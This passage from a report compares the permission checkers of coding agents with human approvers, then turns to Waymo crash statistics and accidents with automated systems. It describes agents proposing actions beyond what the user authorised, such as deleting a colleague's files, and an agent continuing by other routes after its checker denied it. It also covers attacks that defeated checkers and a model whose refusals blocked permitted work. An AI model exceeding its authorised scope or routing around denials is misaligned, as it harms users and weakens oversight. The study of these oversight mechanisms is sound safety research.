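It's harder to say how far the result applies outside the experiment. The testers had none of their own systems or data at risk. Someone whose customer records are at stake may read more carefully, but they would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the checker. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which suits a checker trained to recognise danger. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't keep people safe. But he points out that the checker still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation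 of Anthropic's safety claims.

### People who do better

A smaller experiment found that people can catch far more than 13.6%. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

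In one group, people had to approve or block each of an AI agent's 18 actions, and they blocked about 60% of the seven unrequested ones. In another group, an AI model allowed eight of the actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. People then blocked 54% of the unrequested actions. With 78 people, the difference between the groups is too small to be conclusive. If the model had blocked all ten actions itself, none of the unrequested ones would have run, but neither would three necessary ones.

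Not every approval was a mistake, because most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight, even though nobody had asked it to. Excluding that call, the first group approved 32% of the unrequested actions and the second group approved 40%.

Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they saw at most 18 requests, each describing the recipient, amount or data in plain language, and because the errands were of a familiar kind. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered. Yan's participants had nothing real to lose either, so indifference alone can't explain why Anthropic's testers approved so much.

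### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. One scale ran from 0 (an easily reversed change) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Another measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those in which people approved the actions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm means a grade of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

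The sessions were not randomly assigned to manual approval or auto mode, so developers may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Those sessions would then contain more harm however well people reviewed them. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more than 2.6 times as large a share of auto mode sessions as of manual ones, serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. However, auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm and makes the result more impressive. The comparison supports the experiment but is not strong evidence on its own.

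### Rules that nobody has stated

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independent researchers Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested permission checkers on requests that leave out something important. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which a user asks an agent to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches (separate lines of work on a program's code). Each request has a fixed list of things the agent may change. Similar things nearby, often belonging to someone else, are off limits.

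In April 2026, in a test that Ji and colleagues designed around unclear permission, Claude Code's checker missed 81% of the forbidden actions (95% interval 74% to 87%). Over a third of the actions that changed anything were file edits inside the project, which run without a check. Of the forbidden actions that reached the AI model, it missed 70%, and it blocked 32% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these figures don't contradict the 17% from Anthropic's 52 cases, because those cases came from ordinary work.

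In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same requests on newer versions of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). These products' permission checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
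|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the three products. The table can't be used to rank the products, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions. The samples are also small: Claude Code's included only 24 out-of-scope actions, so its checker's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. When Yang and colleagues sent the checker the same 24 actions twice more, it approved 10 and then 16.

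Unstated rules explain most of these misses. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files from a range of tickets. The benchmark allowed the agent to delete only that user's own files, but the request didn't say so. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

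Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated whose property the agent could change, in which environment, and for which part of the software. They sent the same actions to the checkers again:

| Product | Misses without the rules | Misses with the rules | False alarms without the rules | False alarms with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
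| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A stricter threshold would have reduced misses but raised more false alarms. Stating the rules reduced both, because it gave the checkers information they had lacked. Using a more capable model did not have the same effect. In Codex and Qwen Code, the stronger models that Yang and colleagues tried missed slightly more. In Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer whenever the slower check was needed, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On another set of tasks, this raised the number of permitted actions it blocked from 23 to 134 out of 224.

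The rules helped the agents even more than they helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 requests on each product with the rules included, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks finished correctly rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex, and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

Some of the remaining errors came from how Codex combines its checker's ratings of how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run with the rules included, the checker approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. Zabolotnii's separate gates are meant to prevent a lower risk rating from making up for poor authorisation in this way.

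### How the results fit together

Anthropic's experiment and the November study tested different abilities. Anthropic's testers and checker had to recognise commands that would be dangerous no matter who asked for them. On AmPermBench, the commands were often ordinary, and the checker had to work out whose files or jobs the user meant. A checker can be good at noticing that a command deletes things without knowing which things it is allowed to delete.

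Results for Codex show the same contrast, though they include no comparison with human reviewers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's checker caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent exposed data, weakened security or did something irreversible. A later version of the checker caught 7% on AmPermBench.

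How often a checker fails in practice therefore depends on the mix of cases, and nobody has published the real mix. Suppose a checker misses 11% of obvious dangers and 54% of actions that break unstated rules. It would miss about 20% of harmful actions if four-fifths of them were obvious, but about 45% if only a fifth were.

The November study also had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show that people would do better. A user has an advantage over the checker because they know which files are theirs without having to write it down. But they lose that advantage if they don't read the request, or if the request shows a job number without the owner's name.

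The missing rules don't excuse every miss either. Under Anthropic's own standard, anything an agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting them in bulk. A checker that followed this standard would have blocked more of the vague cases or asked the user about them.

The rules in the November study were also better than most users would write, because Yang and colleagues took complete and correct rules from the benchmark's answer key. Yan let a third group of participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. For 114 of the 140 rules, they chose to be asked each time. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and blocked fewer overall than the group that was asked about every action. A company can avoid some of these problems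 by having an administrator write the rules once for everyone.

### Judging what a command does

Even with complete rules, a checker needs information about what a command will change. Yang and colleagues found this with an agent that cancelled jobs by number. Given the rules but not the results of earlier commands, a range of models missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations. They missed 4% when they were also given those results, which showed who owned each job. Anthropic withholds command results from Claude Code's checker to keep out hostile text.

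In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose running each command in a sealed copy of the project first. Their system, Caper, records which files the command changed and what it tried to send over the network. An AI model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the project to its earlier state and tells the agent why.

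In Wu and colleagues' experiment on 682 tasks that could easily lead to harm, 19.7% ended in harm with no checker, 14.8% with Claude Code's auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. The agent safely completed 57.4% of the tasks with no checker, 44.0% with auto mode and 48.6% with Caper. The researchers used models from other companies as both the agent and the checker, so these figures don't describe auto mode as Anthropic sells it.

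Another experiment used pairs of projects in which the same request led to the same command, but the command destroyed a file in only one of them. A model that read the conversation and the command blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions. With the record of what had happened, it blocked only 1.0%, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. Asking the model to predict the command's effects reduced harm by the same amount, but it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions.

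The method adds about half a second to each approved command, which is an acceptable delay for a coding agent. It works only if the trial run can't affect anything outside the copy, because the system can restore files but has no way to recall a message once it is sent. It would therefore help little with an agent whose job is to send payments or email.

### Defaults and personal review

On August 14, 2026, Claude Code made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans. According to the current documentation, recent versions use it by default on every plan for sessions a person starts in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that have the settings for American health-privacy law. Unattended runs also start with manual approval, and in these Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program allows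 it. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

More people now depend on how the checker handles deliberate attacks. Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models in auto mode for Anthropic, using hostile text meant to redirect the agent. No attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If the repeats count as independent trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. If the repeats add no information, the bound is about 4%. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded without the checker, so the test mostly shows how well the models resisted on their own. In other tests, researchers have defeated permission checkers, including OpenAI's, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge.

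Anthropic still advises people to personally review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. This seems to conflict with an experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and only about 17% before they had seen many requests. The advice makes more sense if reviews are rare and the reviewer has information the automatic checker lacks, such as which database holds the customers' orders.

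Automatic checking can make human reviews rare. In an example from OpenAI's own use, an agent took 10,000 actions, of which 720 would have needed approval under the manual settings. The checker approved 713 of them and denied seven. The agent found another way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask a person about the other three, few enough that the person could spend ten minutes on each.

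Users can also choose which actions always need their approval. In Claude Code, a rule can require a person to approve publishing code, while the checker handles the agent's other actions. A rule that forbids an action is safer than an instruction telling the agent not to do it. The checker enforces these instructions too, but it rereads them from the conversation each time, and a long session may drop the message that contained them.

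Experienced users already seem to have moved towards monitoring agents and intervening when needed, rather than approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupted the agent more often. For actions that still need approval, *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could undo them afterwards.

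## Records of automatic systems in service

Experiments use cases that researchers chose, and their participants usually face no real consequences. A service record covers the cases a system met in use, including events too rare to appear in most trials. But nobody assigned those cases at random, so interpreting the record requires a fair comparison group. The same difficulty arose with Claude Code's flagged sessions.

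Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the most detailed public records. Remote staff can send guidance when a car's software can't reliably determine how to proceed, but they can't review its decision to brake for a pedestrian.

### Waymo's injury crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. According to Waymo's own analysis, they had 82% fewer crashes in which anyone was hurt than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The analysis counts these crashes regardless of who was at fault.

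| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
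| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These rates imply about 182 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance. The percentages differ between cities mostly because the human rates differ. Waymo's rate was 28% higher in Los Angeles than in San Francisco, but the human rate in San Francisco was 2.7 times the human rate in Los Angeles. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how Waymo calculates the human rate.

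The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers. They start with police crash reports and official mileage figures for passenger vehicles in the places where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. They then give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile.

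Waymo also raises the human rate to include injury crashes that police never hear of, which the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates at 32% of the total. If police reports cover 68% of human injury crashes, the human rate without this adjustment would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. American crashes involve an average of 1.8 vehicles, so in a comparison with Waymo's cars, dividing crashes by total miles would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

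The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because human mileage figures aren't available by the hour. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if taxis do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do, the comparison understates Waymo's safety relative to human drivers.

### An independent count

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* concedes that the case would be more credible if someone other than Waymo had made it. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

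Companies that operate driverless cars have to report far more trivial incidents than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues therefore judged from each incident's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They considered 78% of the incidents they coded too minor, and counted the doubtful ones as reportable. That left 64 crashes of Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

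Without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, the two studies' injury crash rates for human drivers are similar in Phoenix and Los Angeles but not in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark would be 1.33 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, the same as the IIHS figure, and 1.69 in Los Angeles, where the IIHS figure is 1.73. In San Francisco it would be 4.56, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. The gap is more likely due to the areas covered than to the studies' different years. The IIHS area includes Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the districts where its taxis drive. Even against the lower human rate, Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, so the choice of benchmark changes the size of the reduction there but doesn't remove it.

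Some of the breakdowns rest on very few crashes. Waymo's rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with a confidence interval from 62% lower to 3.7 times the human rate. Waymo's longer record has nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from human drivers.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports its president's conclusion that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". IIHS had to take the mileage from Waymo, because no national rule requires companies to report it. Most of Waymo's competitors publish little or nothing, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. This method can't detect a higher overall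 crash rate, because doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave the mix unchanged.

### Easier roads, empty cars and remote helpers

Some researchers are not convinced that robotaxis are safer than human drivers. Henry Liu, who leads a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper (2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*) that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. He also objected that the company controls which information it shares. The IIHS data partly support his point about roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, though the limit was unknown for almost a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. Weighting the benchmark by district removes part of this difference, but streets within a district also vary.

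Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out to Zipper that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven with nobody in the car. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars that crashed were empty, so they had no passengers to injure. The empty cars probably explain little of the 82% reduction, because airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82% less frequent.

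The effect of remote staff is harder to account for. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim should include how much human help the cars receive. An outside auditor found that Waymo's remote assistance follows industry practice, but that finding doesn't separate the staff's contribution from the software's. The crash record therefore reflects the cars and staff together, and a company that copied the software but employed far fewer remote staff could not assume the same results.

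The average human driver is also a low standard in one respect, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo describes a study with the insurer Swiss Re that used a somewhat stricter standard, drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers of all cars.

Professional drivers might be a better comparison for a taxi service. Impact NYC said in a report that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects the claim. Any such comparison has to allow for differences between cities. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have serious crashes almost four times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

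### Why deaths remain hard to compare

When Zipper wrote in January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or one for every 63.5 million miles. They were not directly responsible for either crash. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, compared this rate with about one death for every 80 million miles of American driving, which makes Waymo look worse than human drivers.

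But the two figures count different things. A two-car collision that kills one person adds one death to the national total, but both cars were in a fatal crash. The IIHS data are closer to comparable because they count each driver involved. On ordinary roads in Waymo's areas, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. By that measure, Waymo looks better than human drivers.

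Neither comparison means much with so few crashes. At the human rate of one fatal crash per 45 million miles, Waymo's cars would have been in 2.8 such crashes on average over 127 million miles, with a 47% chance of being in two or fewer. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles, enough for about 44 fatal crashes at the human rate.

Counts of crash involvement also include crashes that no driver could have prevented. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Leaving out such cases would require someone to judge fault in every human driver's crash too.

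Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to compare deaths alone, so it counts crashes that caused death or serious injury together. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The simulations can't include deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because they are all based on crashes that human drivers had.

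### Software that changes during the count

The 271 million miles combine driving by many versions of the software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should restart the count after each major update. Waymo replies that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse, and that it tests each version before release.

Waymo's growth has weakened that reply. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, about 50 million of them in the previous three months. If a major update came out every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have about 11 at their usual rate. That is enough to judge each version on injury crashes, though only after it has driven those miles. Human drivers would have only 0.4 fatal crashes over the same distance, which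 is too few to judge each version on deaths.

Reporting rules can also change while crashes are being counted. Waymo (2025) notes that amended federal rules took effect in June 2025. These rules set minimum amounts of property damage for reporting, so a fall in the total number of reported crashes is hard to interpret. Companies must still report crashes that cause injuries or inflate airbags, so the main results are less affected.

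### Emergency braking and ground collision avoidance

Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash seems imminent and leaves the rest of the driving to a person. According to Waymo, it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. Such crashes make up about a quarter of all crashes, so the system would prevent about one crash in eight.

Braking earlier would prevent more collisions, but the system would also brake for drivers who were about to steer round the obstacle. Suppose a car approaches a stationary one at 54 km/h and its brakes can slow it at 6 metres per second squared. A driver who swerves with a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared needs one second to move two metres to the side.

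| When the brakes act | Speed at impact | Could the driver still have steered clear? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 seconds before impact | The car just stops in time | Yes |
| 1 second before | 24 km/h | Only just |
| 0.6 seconds before | 39 km/h | No |

The conflict is worse at higher speeds. At 108 km/h, the brakes must act 2.5 seconds before impact to prevent the crash, but the driver can still avoid it by swerving one second before impact. If the system waited until swerving was impossible, the car would hit the obstacle at about 84 km/h. If it braked early enough to prevent the crash, it would sometimes brake hard when the driver had the situation under control and other cars were close behind.

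In 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars because a fault in a software update could make them brake for no reason.

Rear-end crashes are a rough check on whether driverless cars brake needlessly. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or inflated an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A high share could mean that the car brakes too readily or that it rarely causes other kinds of crash, so the rate of rear-end crashes is more informative. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human drivers' cars, with a confidence interval from 65% less to 3% more.

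Investigators can check whether the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a pilot by extending the aircraft's recorded path to see whether it would have hit the ground. They therefore don't need a comparison group to show that the system saves lives. By the early 2020s, it had saved more than ten F-16 pilots. Its designers feared that needless pull-ups would lead pilots to switch it off, and the number of saves doesn't include crashes that happened because a pilot had done so. An air force would learn more by also recording how many hours pilots fly with the system off, and whether those hours increase after a needless pull-up.

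### Errors that leave no record

Many wrong decisions by automatic systems leave no evidence that they were wrong. Suppose a bank's software blocks card payments that look fraudulent. If it misses a fraud, the customer will probably notice the payment and complain. If it blocks a genuine payment, the customer may use another card and never tell the bank. The bank's records will therefore include most of the missed frauds but only some of the false alarms, so software that blocks too many payments will look better than it is.

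The bank could estimate how often the software blocks genuine payments by letting a small random sample of blocked payments through. If the software blocks 1,000 payments a day and the bank lets 20 of them through, it will have results for 1,000 payments after 50 days. If 600 prove genuine, about 60% of the software's blocks are wrong. The bank has to pay for the 400 frauds, so it might limit the sample to small payments, but then it would learn nothing about large ones.

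The harm from a wrongly blocked payment varies between customers, so even an accurate count of wrongful blocks would not measure it. A customer with a second card loses a minute, while one with no other way to pay may be unable to buy medicine or get home. The bank could ask a sample of wrongly blocked customers what happened next, and a security team that isolates computers could ask the people who lost access.

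Engineers can check whether an emergency brake's hard stops were necessary by reviewing recordings of a random sample of them, including stops that nobody complained about. They can't randomly withhold braking to find out, because the car could hit a pedestrian.

A crash rate doesn't include the time that other drivers lose when automated cars block traffic. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, for example, many Waymo cars stopped and jammed major intersections.

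### Widening authority in stages

Operators can limit the harm from undiscovered errors by giving a system authority in stages. In a silent trial, the system records what it would do while people make the decisions. The ransomware program, for instance, could list the computers it would have isolated over three months. Its operators could then examine every case in which its choice differed from the staff's.

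A silent trial costs little and can't do harm, but it leaves some disagreements unresolved. If the staff isolated a computer that the program would have left alone, nobody can be sure whether an attack would have followed otherwise. With a car, everything that happens after the first disagreement follows from the driver's choice. If the software would have braked and the driver did not, engineers need a simulation to estimate what braking would have led to.

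The next stage is a small release in which the system's decisions take effect. If the company chooses the protected computers at random, it can compare them fairly with the others. The group should also be small enough that the company could repair the damage if the program isolated every computer in it at once.

Waymo began testing with drivers at the wheel and expanded one city at a time. According to Teoh and colleagues, its driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, they covered 70,000 miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024.

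An automatic system's record in earlier cities is only partial evidence of how it will perform in a new one. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Atlanta, where Waymo expected about 1.2 from human drivers. Human drivers would still have had a 30% chance of having none, so most of the reason to trust the cars in Atlanta came from other cities.

The operator also has to decide beforehand what evidence would reverse an expansion. For Waymo, it would be better to compare the crash rate with the system's own past record than with the human rate, because its cars could have more than five times as many injury crashes as they do now and still stay below the human rate. Waymo's cars normally have about 6.7 injury crashes in 10 million miles, which they now drive in under three weeks. A rule requiring a pause at 14 or more would give a false alarm in about 1% of such periods. But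 if an update doubled the crash rate, the rule would detect it in the first period only 47% of the time.

### The freeway pause

Crash counts are therefore too slow to be the only trigger. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of events that were not crashes. The department found "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, according to a November 2026 *Fortune* article.

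Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the order applied only to California. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*). The wider pause makes sense because one car's mistake is strong evidence that other cars running the same software could make it too.

The 82% reduction in injury crashes applies only to ordinary streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. It is therefore no argument against the freeway pause. The shortage of freeway data also means that nobody can say whether the pause makes travel safer. Some passengers will take the freeway with a human driver instead, and Waymo's cars might still have been safer than those drivers overall.

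Waymo's pause removed its cars' authority to act alone only on freeways, where the evidence was bad. The cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, and the company said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Freeway driving therefore returned to an earlier stage, in which a person can correct the car.

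This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California. Resuming after the first halt may have been reasonable on the evidence at the time, but the second is a good reason to ask for more evidence before the next return. As with stopped school buses, many miles without a crash would be weak evidence about construction zones. A better test would count the closures the cars met with a specialist on board, and how often the cars would have driven into them. 300 closures without an error would support a failure rate below 1%, provided that they included night work, missing cones and police directing traffic by hand.

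## Reports of accidents in which losses grew before anyone could act

Waymo stopped its freeway rides before anyone reported an injury, but in the next five cases, losses grew before the people responsible could stop them. Accident reports can show step by step how a loss grew and which limit or fallback would have contained it, but not how often such failures happen.

### Patriot missiles fired at allied aircraft

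At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

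Patriot was one of the first American weapons that could apply lethal force in combat with little human oversight. It has an automatic and a semi-automatic mode, as the psychologist John Hawley explains in a paper for the think tank CNAS (2017). But the crew themselves launched the missile that hit the Tornado. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had about one minute to decide.

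The crew could have held fire, but they had little reason to doubt the computer. Their training taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it did not focus on recognising false alarms. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world. The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

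Other safeguards failed too. Military aircraft carry a device that answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly. The Tornado's device had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but nobody had loaded it into the Patriot battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, but the term refers to this isolation, not to automatic firing.

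If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the Tornado had really been a missile, but the crew could have waited for part of the minute they had.

On April 2, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, so narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have prevented the shootdown.

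The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, concluded more generally that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks and were a poor match for this war. A battery needs stronger evidence before it fires when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. Over 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The batteries shot down two of those aircraft, which was only one for every 20,500 flights but 18% of the 11 engagements. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that share unacceptable. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles, the same two errors would have been only about 1% of engagements.

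The board recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they also had information that the computer lacked. Its other recommendations look more useful. One was to repair the identification system, which had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. Another was to set aside safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would protect them without anyone having to judge correctly in the last minute.

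### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software sent millions of unwanted orders to stock exchanges. The details come from the Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had filled the original order. The servers still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, staff moved the counter that stopped this function when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function.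 On the eighth server, that setting still started the old function, which no longer had a working counter to stop it.

From 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Staff didn't usually read such messages, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Over the next 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks, with a short position of about $3.15 billion in others.

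The account that collected these trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop new orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the positions' value. At those average rates, even a $100 million limit that blocked new orders would have stopped the software within 41 seconds and kept the loss to about $7 million. American trading rules already required automatic limits of this kind.

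Senior staff at Knight noticed the growing positions when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from because the account mixed trades from several sources. The monitoring screen did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the software kept trading.

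One attempted repair made the loss worse. Knight's engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started the old function on those servers too. Reverting a bad update is often sensible, but here the previous version contained the fault. Disconnecting all eight servers first would have lost Knight some business but given the engineers time to find the cause safely.

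Knight had received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not check whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders without limit.

### The Cruise car that pulled over

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her trapped underneath. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by a law firm and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table gives times from the moment the taxi hit her.

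| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds before | A Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 seconds before | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| 0.25 seconds before | The Cruise car's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds after | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds after | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect to the car |
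| 5.8 seconds after | The software detects a wheel problem and begins a second stop |
| 8.8 seconds after | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

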